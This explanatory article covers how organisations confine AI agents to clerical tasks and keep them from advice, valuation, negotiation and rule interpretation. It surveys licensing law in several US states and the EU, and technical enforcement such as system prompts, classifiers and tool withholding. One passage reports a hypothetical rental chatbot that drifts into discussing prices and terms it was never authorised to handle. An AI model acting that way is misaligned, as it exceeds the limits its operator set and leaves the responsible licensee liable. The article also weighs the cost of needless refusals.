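# Keeping AI agents out of advice, valuation and rule interpretation, and how those limits weaken

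## What the limits are and why certain judgements are reserved for people

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation, such as looking up records, filling in forms, booking appointments and passing messages. Many organisations that use such agents forbid them to give professional judgements. This kind of rule is a scope restriction, which allows the agent to do some kinds of task and requires it to decline the others or hand them to a person, which practitioners call escalation. Unlike the better-known rules that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons or fraud, scope restrictions exclude tasks that are harmless in themselves and that people pay surveyors, brokers and lawyers to do every day.

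Similar restrictions appear across the service trades. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission's *Using Chatbots & Automated Responses in Real Estate* recommends chatbots for common questions and scheduling, but tells estate agents not to use them for legal, financial or brokerage guidance beyond what the rules permit. *AI Chatbots in Insurance Agencies*, from the insurer Utica National, draws nearly the same line for insurance sales. It lets chatbots handle billing inquiries, office hours and definitions of terms, but leaves recommendations about cover and the interpretation of policy wording to licensed agents. It states that "a chatbot's capability does not define its appropriateness", and its rule of thumb is that a chatbot should not do what a human would need a licence to do.

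### A home-selling assistant

Suppose a small estate agency puts an assistant on its website to help sell a house. The agency acts for the seller, the asking price is $410,000, and a tenant rents the basement flat. In one afternoon the assistant receives five requests:

1. A buyer asks for the viewing times.
2. The seller asks what the house is really worth.
3. The seller asks whether to accept an offer of $390,000.
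4. The seller asks the assistant to bargain the buyer up to $400,000.
5. The tenant asks whether the lease allows a dog.

The request for viewing times is in scope because the times are in the diary, everyone who looks there finds the same answer, and a mistake means a wasted trip for somebody. The other four requests are out of scope, but each closely resembles one that looks harmless. Long before chatbots, estate agencies had to sort requests in this way for office staff who hold no licence. The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (2026) states that using an AI tool for licensed work may be equivalent to asking an unlicensed assistant to do it. The older lists of what such assistants may do are therefore a fair guide to which requests are hard to sort.

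A valuation is a judgement of what a particular asset is worth that someone may rely on, whereas a list of recent sales is only information. *Unlicensed Assistants* (Osborne, 2019), guidance from an investigator at Maine's regulator, lets office staff gather public information for a comparative market analysis, which estimates the likely price from similar sales, but leaves the analysis to the broker. By that standard, the assistant could send the seller all eleven sales on the nearby streets in the past year. But if it sends only three, at $385,000, $402,000 and $431,000, the seller may take the average, $406,000, and believe she has a valuation. Another three would have given another figure, and deciding which sales to include, such as counting the house with the new kitchen but not the one on the main road, is a large part of a valuer's work.

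Surveyors draw the line differently, since for them a figure alone may not count as a valuation. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) sets widely used valuation standards known as the Red Book. According to its *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025), the output of a program that estimates prices from data does not comply with these standards until a valuer has applied professional judgement to it. A seller who sees the figure on a screen cannot tell whether a valuer has done so.

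Telling the seller whether to take the $390,000 offer would be tailored advice, meaning a recommendation fitted to one person's circumstances, rather than general information. The assistant may explain that an offer can depend on the buyer's mortgage, but it may not tell her to accept. If she has mentioned that she must move by June and the assistant replies that sellers with a deadline often settle for five per cent less, she will very likely take that as a recommendation, even though it is general in form. Utica National has agencies ask whether the client could interpret a response as advice.

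Negotiation means bargaining over terms on someone's behalf, with some freedom over what to offer, concede or reveal. An assistant doesn't need that freedom to pass the seller's exact words to the buyer, but it does have to decide how to reply if the buyer asks whether there is any flexibility. "The seller hopes to move by June" may be a true and polite answer, but it reveals a deadline that may be worth several thousand dollars to the buyer. British Columbia's *Real Estate Services Act* (2004) requires a licence for presenting offers as well as negotiating the price when these are paid services, so an unlicensed helper there can't be paid even to present an offer.

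Rule interpretation is saying what a law, policy or contract means for a particular set of facts. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Title 68*, an unlicensed assistant may not explain or interpret a lease for anyone, while Maine lets one hand out objective written information. Choosing which clause to quote can itself involve interpretation, even though quoting a clause seems safe under these rules and applying it does not. Suppose clause 9 of a lease bars animals likely to cause a nuisance unless the landlord consents, and clause 22 makes an exception for assistance dogs. An assistant that replies with clause 9 alone has already treated it as the clause that governs and passed over the exception. Applying clause 9 requires further judgements, such as whether an elderly terrier is likely to cause a nuisance and whether a friendly email from the landlord two years ago counts as consent.

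### Reasons for the reservation

Regulators and professional bodies rely most on the argument that someone must answer for a judgement that turns out badly. The California Department of Real Estate holds the licensee and the responsible broker accountable, not the technology provider. RICS, the surveyors' body, says in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* that a surveyor must take responsibility for the result and that the AI system cannot. The philosopher James Moor had already written that "one cannot sue a computer" in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979).

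Answerability alone is a reason to have a responsible person behind the AI agent, but not enough reason to have a person make the judgement. An agency could let its assistant value houses and pay for the mistakes. The case for human judgement is stronger if answerability also requires that whoever could lose a licence had a real chance to check the work. A person would then have to review each answer before it goes out, which isn't possible when an assistant replies within seconds at midnight.

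Professionals also owe their clients care and loyalty. British Columbia's financial regulator, BCFSA, says in its *Artificial Intelligence Guideline* that licensees must meet their duties of honesty and of reasonable care and skill whatever software they use. Loyalty is harder to pass on to a machine. RISMedia (2026), a property trade outlet, reported on a $50 million deal that almost fell through after the buyer and seller each consulted ChatGPT and became convinced they were getting the worse of it. The broker, Serhant, blamed the framing of their questions, since a person who asks whether he is overpaying has already told the chatbot what he suspects. This is one anecdote from someone with a commercial interest in human brokers, but the mechanism is plausible. The home-selling assistant has a clearer conflict because it works for the seller, while the buyer and the tenant may well talk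 to it as if it worked for them.

Clients also often cannot tell good judgement from bad, even afterwards. The seller who takes $390,000 never learns what the next month would have brought. Economists call such services credence goods, and licensing is one remedy, because an examiner can test the practitioner when the customer can't. Moor distinguished between decisions made under clear and fuzzy standards. Under clear standards, every decision turns out right or wrong, so a track record shows whether the decision maker is competent. Under fuzzy standards, the record is unclear and one has to look at the reasons offered. He cited MYCIN, a medical program with over 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its choice of therapy acceptable in 75% of cases.

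Under this test, the case for reserving advice is stronger than the case for reserving valuation. Anyone with the data can score a thousand valuations against the prices the houses sold for, but advice to accept an offer can't be scored that way.

Another reason, which the lease shows, is that general rules need discretion in particular cases. The phrase "likely to cause a nuisance" leaves the hard cases for someone to decide later, on facts that are not in the document, such as how thin the floors are. The Mississippi Real Estate Commission's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Real Estate Licensees* (2026) raises a similar problem with automated valuation, because the software cannot assess a property's physical condition, the atmosphere of the neighbourhood or recent unrecorded renovations. Some of that is only missing information, and photographs or an inspection report would supply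 part of it. The rest is a matter of authority. Moor distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power to. Similarly, an assistant might predict very accurately how a court would read clause 9, but that prediction would not count as the landlord's consent.

### Weizenbaum's argument and the access objection

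Better software would weaken some of these reasons. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the 1966 chatbot ELIZA, wanted a reason that would hold however much software improved. It had troubled him that users believed ELIZA was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes reach "correct" ones, but he wrote, "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks" (reprinted in David Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

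Weizenbaum's argument for reserving some decisions for people set no upper bound on a computer's intelligence, as he pointed out in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. Within that range, no human being should accept the grounds for a computer's decisions, however often those decisions turned out right. He therefore considered the limits on computers ethical and held that they should not be given tasks that demand wisdom. McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that patients treated by a computer would come to regard themselves as mere objects.

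Moor thought "bases", Weizenbaum's term for those grounds, was ambiguous. If it means the computer's internal operation, people routinely judge one another competent without inspecting that. If it means the justifications a computer could give, these might one day be excellent, and whether they are is an empirical question. An informed outsider can judge other people's affairs competently, just as a computer that never has an infection may be good at treating them. Moor kept one absolute prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, and would use results to settle which other decisions they should make.

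Weizenbaum's cases were the judge and the psychiatrist, where being heard by a fellow human being is arguably part of what the person came for, but nobody goes to a valuer for that. His argument has some force for the $390,000 offer, to the extent that the answer depends on what the seller wants from the rest of her life. Even so, it supports reserving far fewer judgements for people than regulators and insurers now recommend.

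It also has to account for people who would go without human advice. The tenant is not going to hire a lawyer over a terrier, so her alternative to a machine's reading of the lease is no reading at all. Telling her that she ought not to accept the machine's grounds does little to help her. Moor argued that if a computer's medical suggestions would save significantly more lives than human decisions, there is a powerful moral argument for letting the computer decide. His approach favours the tenant, because the case for the computer is easier to make when no human decision is available.

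Stories of people who manage without a professional are easier to find than measurements of what they gain. American Banker's *What happens when you use ChatGPT to sell your home?* describes how Robert Levine of South Florida used ChatGPT as his estate agent for much of the process, including pricing, and claimed meaningful savings. One sale cannot show what an agent would have obtained, and choosing to do without an agent is different from being unable to pay for one. The case does show that restricting one agency's assistant doesn't stop people from getting the judgement from another chatbot, with no licensed person responsible for the answer.

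The access objection is a sound argument against a flat ban on agents giving everyday advice and interpreting rules. It does not remove the need for someone to be answerable, because clients with little money are the least able to recover from a wrong answer or to sue over one. The objection therefore supports the view that agents should answer more of these questions, with a firm liable for the answers.

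### Two errors

An AI agent under any limit can answer what it should decline or decline what it should answer, and reducing one error usually increases the other. If a buyer asks how old the roof is and the agency's printed listing gives the year, an unlicensed assistant in Maine may read it out. The Mississippi Real Estate Commission's *Guidelines for Unlicensed Assistants* (2025) confine such an assistant to confirming that the house is for sale, naming the real estate agent and giving what a simple classified advertisement would contain. The Maryland Department of Labor lets unlicensed staff use web chat to arrange appointments but bars them from answering any questions on listings. The stricter rules prevent some misstatements but send many harmless questions to a broker who may be out.

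Let *p* be the probability that a request is out of scope, *A* the harm of answering an out-of-scope request and *D* the harm of declining a proper one. Declining does less expected harm than answering when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or *p* > *D*/(*A* + *D*). If an improper answer does nineteen times the harm of a needless refusal, the agent should decline any request with more than a 5% chance of being out of scope.

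The share of requests that are out of scope also matters. If 50 of 1,000 requests are out of scope, and an assistant errs on a tenth of those and a tenth of the rest, it gives 5 improper answers and 95 needless refusals. The two groups do equal harm if one improper answer is as harmful as 19 needless refusals.

An improper answer can expose the agency to a lawsuit or the loss of its licence, whereas a needless refusal harms the client, who usually just leaves. A firm that fears liability will therefore set the limits too tightly. Commercial pressure can loosen them, and Moor already worried that economic incentives would discourage people from asking how a computer had demonstrated its competence.

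### Authorised expansion and erosion

Limits can change in two ways. One is authorised expansion, in which a responsible body openly decides to widen the agent's scope and gives its reasons. The agency's director might compare two hundred of the assistant's price estimates with the eventual sale prices, conclude that they are good enough, and announce that from March the assistant may give sellers a price range. Regulators change the limits on human professionals openly too. The Maryland Real Estate Commission's *Competitive Market Analysis* records that the commission found its rules on opinions of value confusing, repealed them, and introduced a new one on 19 July 2004. The new rule allows licensees to prepare a market analysis of a specific property if the first page carries a notice that the analysis is not an appraisal.

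A limit erodes when it weakens in practice without anyone deciding on or justifying the change. The firsttuesday Journal, a property trade publication, gives a hypothetical example. A broker installs a chatbot to answer tenants' questions, with rather vague instructions that limit it to giving facts about the rentals and booking appointments. The broker later discovers that it has been discussing prices and terms. The broker never told it to do this but is still liable for failing to supervise it.

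A limit can also erode through steps that each look sensible, until an assistant is valuing houses even though no one at the agency decided that it should. Sellers complain that eleven sales are too many to read, so a developer trims the assistant's list to the three most similar. Someone adds an average at the bottom for convenience. The broker who used to check each list before it went out stops doing so because the lists have always been fine.

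The distinction between authorised expansion and erosion concerns how a change came about, not whether it was good. A director can authorise something reckless, and a limit that eroded may have been too strict. But a decision has an author, a date and stated reasons, which others can use to contest or reverse it, and erosion has none of these. If the broker notices the average at the bottom of the list and says nothing, that is still erosion, because knowing about a change is not the same as deciding on it. If she later tests the figures and approves them in writing, the expansion is authorised only from the date of her approval.

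## How law draws the line

Legislators must write limits that courts can apply to programs nobody has built yet, whereas the director of an estate agency can change her assistant's limits with a memo. Most legislators have started from the laws that license people.

### A will-writing program in Texas

In the late 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than a hundred forms, including wills and leases, which it filled in from the user's answers to questions. A Texas committee that polices unlicensed legal practice sued the company. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas held, in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology*, that selling the program amounted to practising law without a licence, and barred its sale in the state. One reason was that the program adapted the document to the user's answers, which a book of blank forms cannot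 do.

The ban lasted about five months. The Texas legislature amended the statute to exclude from the practice of law any books, forms or software that clearly and conspicuously state that they are no substitute for an attorney's advice. The federal appeals court then set the injunction aside. The program still produced the same will from the same answers, but it was now lawful as long as it carried the disclaimer.

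### New York's comparison with a person

New York's Senate Bill S7263, which is not law, takes the opposite view of labels. Its original version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have forbidden a chatbot's "proprietor" to let it give "any substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would break the state's licensing laws if it came from a natural person. A court would have had to decide whether an unlicensed person who gave the chatbot's answer would have committed the crime of practising a profession without a licence or of using a protected title, or would have broken the rules on who may act as an attorney. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, the bill's sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argued that someone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient ill with bad advice is criminally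 liable, and that chatbots should meet the same standard.

The bill covers law and many other professions, including medicine, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, social work, engineering and architecture. It leaves out estate agents, appraisers and insurance agents, whom New York licenses under other statutes. So of the five requests that reached the home-selling assistant, only the tenant's question about her dog could fall under the bill.

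A 1967 case suggests how a court would treat that question. New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions by Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, because Dacey was addressing the public and not advising a particular client. By that reasoning, the assistant could explain what nuisance clauses usually mean but could not tell this tenant that her terrier was allowed.

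The original text defines a proprietor as any person, company, organisation or government entity that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot used to interact with users. Third-party developers that license their technology to a proprietor do not count. If the estate agency rents a model from OpenAI and puts it on its own website, the agency is the proprietor. OpenAI is the proprietor when it offers ChatGPT directly to the public. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects difficulty with the cases in between, because the maker of the base model, the vendor that adapts it, the integrator and the owner of the website may all be separate firms, and several might qualify.

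Anyone harmed could have sued the proprietor for actual damages, and also for costs and attorneys' fees if the violation was wilful. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not have been a defence. This follows from the comparison with a person. Someone who treats patients without a medical licence commits a crime even if he tells them he has none, because licensing protects patients from bad treatment as well as from deceit.

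Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and runs an AI company, argued against the bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He noted that the bill's title concerns impersonation, but its text required no false claim. The text did not define "substantive" or "permit", and without a definition of "permit" a company could not tell whether it would be liable for every output or only for those it had carelessly failed to prevent. Roberts expected providers to disable anything close to legal help, which would hurt people who represent themselves in court. He also thought it unworkable to make judges pretend a machine is a human lawyer.

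That last complaint is the weakest, since courts routinely apply hypothetical tests. The word "substantive" also matters less than Roberts suggests, because an answer would create liability only if it amounted to unlicensed practice. But the law of unlicensed practice is also vague about the line between explaining and advising, even for people. This vagueness is tolerable for people because prosecutors seldom pursue a neighbour who gives an opinion on a lease. A popular chatbot, however, might give thousands of such opinions a day, and under the original bill any user who lost money on one could have sued.

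The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI backs the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), which gives the committee's view and not the association's. The committee has a different worry, that a list of professions running from medicine to optometry and land surveying would make compliance uncertain and discourage legitimate uses. It wanted the legislature to go profession by profession, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake.

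The Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and the changes partly address Roberts's objections. The current text, the New York State Senate's S7263-A, would bar an "operator" (previously a "proprietor") from knowingly letting a chatbot "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner of a covered profession". The bill still makes a comparison with a natural person, but now applies it to the impersonation instead of the advice. It plainly covers a chatbot that introduces itself as Dr Lee and recommends a dose. It probably does not cover one that recommends the same dose without claiming to be anybody, although it does not define "impersonate". The amended text also removes the private right to sue, so only the state's attorney general may bring a case, and can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

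Telling users that they are talking to a machine is still no defence. The operator also cannot plead that it did not know chatbots may not practise, although the attorney general would presumably have to show that the operator knew about the impersonation. A new exception protects the operator when a user causes the impersonation by intentionally getting round the safeguards or the terms of service. This could let companies use disclaimers as a defence after all. A company might write into its terms that users must not ask the chatbot to act as a lawyer, and then blame the user who asks.

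The amended bill, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and was still listed there in November. Its Assembly companion had reached third reading on 1 June. On 5 August, Gonzalez introduced S10675, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which also went to Rules. It repeats the amended wording and adds schoolteachers to the covered professions. All of these bills lapse at the end of 2026, when the two-year legislative term ends, unless both houses pass them.

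### Bans on AI therapy

Several states had already taken the single-profession approach that the bar committee recommended, starting with mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada, but the rules it calls bans differ greatly.

Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since 1 July 2026, is the narrowest of these laws. Its one operative sentence, reproduced in LexBlog (2026), bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". A violation costs up to $5,000, and private parties can sue. During the committee hearing, Senator Bo Watson worried that "develops or deploys" would cover developers separately. It does, but a developer is liable only if it makes the claim. A company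 that markets its program as "a companion for hard nights" makes no such claim, whatever the program then tells users.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, restricts both what providers claim about their AI systems and how the systems are designed. A provider may not state or imply that its system can give professional mental health care, or let any avatar pass as a therapist, counsellor or doctor. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care "if provided by a natural person", the same comparison New York uses. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. A general chatbot that a lonely user confides in is not specifically programmed to provide such care, and the act exempts self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care.

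Nevada is stricter with the professionals. A licensed clinician may use AI for scheduling, billing, records and similar support, but must independently check the notes and reports it produces. The clinician may not use it in giving care directly to a patient. So a psychologist cannot give a patient an AI coach for breathing exercises between sessions, even if she reads every exchange, while a software company with no clinician on its staff can sell the same patient a self-help app. This is an odd result for a law about professional care, because only the psychologist could notice the coach giving bad advice.

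Illinois went furthest in regulating the work itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), passed as HB 1806 and in force since 1 August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. That professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

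These definitions can cover ordinary conversation. Suppose a patient writes to a clinic's scheduling assistant, "I can't come on Tuesday, I haven't slept for a week and I can't face anyone." The assistant is allowed to move the appointment. But the act counts emotional support, reassurance or empathy in response to distress as therapeutic communication when it happens in a clinical setting and is intended to address the person's mental health. The assistant might therefore be barred from replying, "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting." If it flags the message to the therapist as a sign of crisis, it has arguably detected a mental state, and the act makes no exception for detection that a professional reviews.

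Other state laws may require a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to for company, to recognise a suicidal message that a clinic's assistant in Illinois may be forbidden to recognise. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that common themes of the twelve state laws on these chatbots include crisis protocols and a ban on misrepresenting the chatbots as licensed professional services.

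The Vermont Legislature's *H.816* (2026) allows only mental health professionals to provide mental health services, except in studies that an ethics or privacy board has approved. Utah permits mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and bars companies from selling what users type (Moen, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, 2026). The California Assembly passed a bill on AI and mental health professionals by 74 votes to 1, and the Senate gave it final approval by 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

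### Classification by function in the EU

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans only a few uses of AI and does not reserve advice for licensed people. It sorts systems by the use their maker intends and attaches duties to those it classes as high-risk. Article 6(2) covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Point 8(a) of that annex includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts, or to do similar work in alternative dispute resolution.

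This is close to a definition of rule interpretation, but it applies only to those who decide disputes. A program that suggests to a judge how clause 9 of the lease applies to an elderly terrier is high-risk, but the same program is not high-risk under this heading when the tenant or her lawyer uses it.

Article 6(3) then takes some systems back out. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

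- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating documents.

A system that profiles individuals cannot use the exemption.

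It is unclear whether the exemption for preparatory work covers legal research. Annex III expressly lists research, but the act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, give indexing and searching files as examples of preparatory work. A tool that returns every judgment containing the words "assistance dog" looks preparatory, but one that returns the three judgments most like the present case has started on the judge's work, much as picking three sales out of eleven starts a valuation.

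The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, is the first to decide whether the exemption applies. Article 6(4) requires it to document its reasoning before the sale, and the act as adopted also requires registration in an EU database. If the system is high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

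The act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment, part of its "Digital Omnibus", that would postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company that supplies courts should use the deadline in the amended regulation, not the one in the 2024 text.

### Appraisals and automated estimates

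Software has a longer history in property valuation than in therapy or the courts, and American law separates automated estimates from appraisals. In 1989, after bad property loans had contributed to the failure of hundreds of savings institutions, Congress pushed the states to license appraisers. Federal banking rules define an appraisal as a written statement, prepared independently and impartially by a licensed or certified appraiser, that gives an opinion of a property's value on a particular date and supports it with market analysis. An automated estimate doesn't qualify, even if it comes closer to the eventual sale price than an appraiser's figure, because no appraiser prepared it.

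As under the RICS standards, an appraiser may use a program's estimate if she finds it credible, but she is responsible for the opinion she signs.

For a home loan of $400,000 or less, federal rules let a bank rely on an "evaluation" instead of an appraisal. An evaluation does not require a licensed appraiser and can draw on an automated model. A buyer who pays $410,000 for the house and puts down a fifth borrows $328,000, so the bank could lend without an appraiser unless its own policy or a firm that buys the loan requires one.

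Six federal agencies adopted a quality-control rule for automated valuation models in 2024, which took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies when a mortgage lender, or a firm that packages mortgages into securities, uses a model to determine the collateral value of a borrower's main home. The institution must have policies and controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, require random testing and comply with anti-discrimination law. The agencies set no maximum error, so each institution has to decide how much error it will accept before it stops using a model. The rule does not apply when a licensed appraiser uses the model in preparing an appraisal.

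The law also leaves alone the estimate that a homeowner looks up out of curiosity. In *Patel v. Zillow* (2019), Illinois homeowners complained that the property website's "Zestimates" undervalued their houses and drove buyers away. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of their suit. It treated a Zestimate as an opinion because it is openly labelled as an estimate, and so not as the kind of false statement that the state's consumer-protection law prohibits. Maryland's rule on market analyses also relies on a label.

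### Estate agents and insurance agents

Estate-agency statutes usually list the acts that only licensed agents may perform. California's Business and Professions Code defines a broker as anyone who sells property, solicits buyers or sellers, or negotiates a purchase on someone else's behalf, for compensation or in expectation of it. The seller who asks the assistant to bargain the buyer up to $400,000 is clearly asking it to negotiate. The agency could hardly argue that the assistant works without compensation, since the agency earns a commission on the sale.

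Insurance law also requires a licence for specific acts. Most American states have adopted some version of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' Producer Licensing Model Act, which requires a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. Negotiating includes advising an actual or prospective purchaser directly about the benefits, terms or conditions of a particular contract, if the adviser also sells insurance or obtains it for purchasers. A chatbot on an insurance agency's website may define "water damage" for a shopper, but telling her that a particular policy would pay for a burst pipe in the basement flat is work that requires a licence.

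The definition fits less well once the pipe has burst, because the policyholder is then asking about a claim, and many states license claims adjusters separately. Under Utica National's blanket rule on policy wording, an agency doesn't have to make that distinction. The rule is probably stricter than the statute in some cases, but an agency still has reason to follow it, because a client wrongly told that she was covered may sue.

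### Who is liable, and how a company stays outside

| Rule | Who is liable | How a company can stay outside it |
|---|---|---|
| New York S7263, original text | The firm that owns, operates or deploys the chatbot | Block answers that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave them |
| New York S7263-A, pending | The same firm, if it knowingly permits the impersonation | Stop the chatbot from posing as a practitioner |
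| Tennessee SB 1580 | The developer or deployer that makes the claim | Make no claim that the system can act as a professional |
| Nevada AB 406 | The firm that operates or provides the system; clinicians answer to their licensing boards | Sell a general or self-help product that does not purport to give professional care |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Whoever offers the therapy, and the professional who delegates too much | Have a licensed professional conduct it, or publish self-help material |
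| EU AI Act, Annex III, point 8(a) | Mainly the provider, with lighter duties for the court | Keep to procedural or preparatory tasks and document why they qualify |
| US rule on automated valuation models | The lender or securitiser | Obtain an appraisal instead |
| Estate-agency and insurance licensing | The firm and its licensees | Confine the assistant to clerical work and pass the rest to a licensee |
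| Texas law since 1999 | The seller of the software | Display a conspicuous notice that it does not replace an attorney |

A company can comply with the rules on claims without changing any of its chatbot's answers. These rules are easy to enforce, because an official can read an advertisement in a minute, and they let people use a machine when no professional is available. But they do little for a user who never believed that the chatbot was a doctor and followed its bad advice anyway. Rules on content protect that user, but someone must decide where information ends and advice begins in each answer. New York's amendment replaced a rule on content with a rule on claims.

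Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" for care and the EU's test of intended use both depend on the maker's purpose. This spares officials from reading transcripts. It also gives companies a reason to describe their products in general terms, and a general-purpose chatbot can give much the same advice as a specialised one.

The rules also differ in whether the liable firm can fix the problem. Under either version of New York's bill, a three-person estate agency is liable for a rented model whose training it cannot alter. Roberts objected that the developer often controls the training and built-in safeguards. The EU's rule puts most of the burden on the provider, who can change the system but may never see how a particular court uses it. Perkins Coie advises companies to settle responsibility in their contracts. Such a contract can require the supplier to reimburse the agency,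 but the agency remains the defendant.

A licensed person's approval often makes the same output lawful. An Illinois therapist can adopt a treatment plan that software drafted, and an appraiser can sign an opinion based partly on a model's estimate. The Illinois act requires "review and approval" but sets no minimum review time and does not require the therapist to record what she checked, so a therapist who approves forty plans in a morning may well have complied.

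## How designers build the limit into an agent, and what controlled tests show

A broker who decides that her AI assistant must not value houses still needs a way to enforce that limit. The language model can write a valuation as easily as it can look up a viewing time, and it has no built-in setting that blocks licensed work. Her developer can give it instructions, screen its inputs and outputs, train it for one job, withhold tools and data, or set rules for passing cases to a person. These measures can back one another up.

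### Five layers

The simplest measure is a paragraph in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of whatever the user types. The developer might use it to tell the assistant to answer questions about viewings, never to estimate a price, and to offer a call with the broker when someone asks for an estimate. Such instructions prevent many violations. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, generated 300 policies for imaginary companies in 30 industries and sent six models single requests that the policies forbade. OpenAI's GPT-4o clearly broke the policy in 9.6% of its answers when the policy was not provided, and in 0.2% when it was in the system prompt. For the weakest of the six, a small Llama model from Meta, the rate fell from 12.7% to 3.9%.

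Instructions fail because the model reads the system prompt as text alongside the conversation and produces a likely continuation, so the broker's rule is only one of several influences on the answer. The model also has to interpret the rule. For example, "Do not estimate prices" doesn't specify whether the model may average the three sales it has just listed.

A screening classifier is a second program that checks each request or draft answer and decides whether to let it through. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) proposes using a smaller model for this, since checking a request against a policy is arguably simpler than carrying out the task. A classifier can stop "What is my house really worth?" even when the main model would have answered. But it cannot interpret "And with the new kitchen?" unless it has the earlier messages. If it screens only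 requests, it will pass a permitted question about recent sales and miss an average that the assistant adds to the answer.

Ordinary content filters don't help, because they are trained to catch violence, abuse and the like. Varshney and colleagues ran one on the answers that the six models gave without a policy. It flagged at most 0.4% of any model's answers as unsafe, although between 9.6% and 19% clearly broke the company's rules. A purpose-built classifier needs a definition of the line between information and advice, which is no easier to write for software than for a statute. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring compliance, classifies a chatbot's summary of a bank's annual report, including the bank's forecast of 4–6% growth, as information that needs no referral to a professional, but calls that classification borderline. Someone who owns the bank's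 shares might well read the forecast as a reason to keep them.

Developers can also train the model further on examples in which it answers questions from one field and declines the rest. The refusals then don't depend on a written instruction that somebody might leave out. However, the examples cannot cover every request, the model keeps much of its general knowledge, and changing the rules may require more training. Activation steering, a lighter method, adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses it to make refusals configurable in models that handle images as well as text, and scores how well the models refuse out-of-scope questions without refusing too much.

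Developers can limit an agent through the software around the model by withholding tools and data. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that searches the diary or sends an email, and the developer decides which functions exist.

Escalation rules specify when the agent should hand a client over to a person, for example when the client asks about price or mentions a lawyer. With such a rule, a seller who can't get a price estimate from the agent can still get one from the broker. The rules fail when the agent doesn't recognise that one applies, when nobody is on duty, or when the client leaves before the handover.

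### Limits that the agent cannot exceed

Designers can make an improper action impossible by withholding the tool it requires, whereas instructions, classifiers and training only make an improper answer less likely. An assistant with no function for submitting a counter-offer cannot submit one, no matter what the buyer types or how badly the assistant misreads its instructions. It also cannot reveal that the seller must move by June if nobody gave it that information.

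Designers can also leave the tool in place and have conventional software check every call against written rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this with three leading models in simulated customer service, with rules on matters such as eligibility, consent and the order of steps. When the software blocked calls that broke the rules, the agents complied better and completed their tasks about as often as they did without it. The median check took less than a millisecond.

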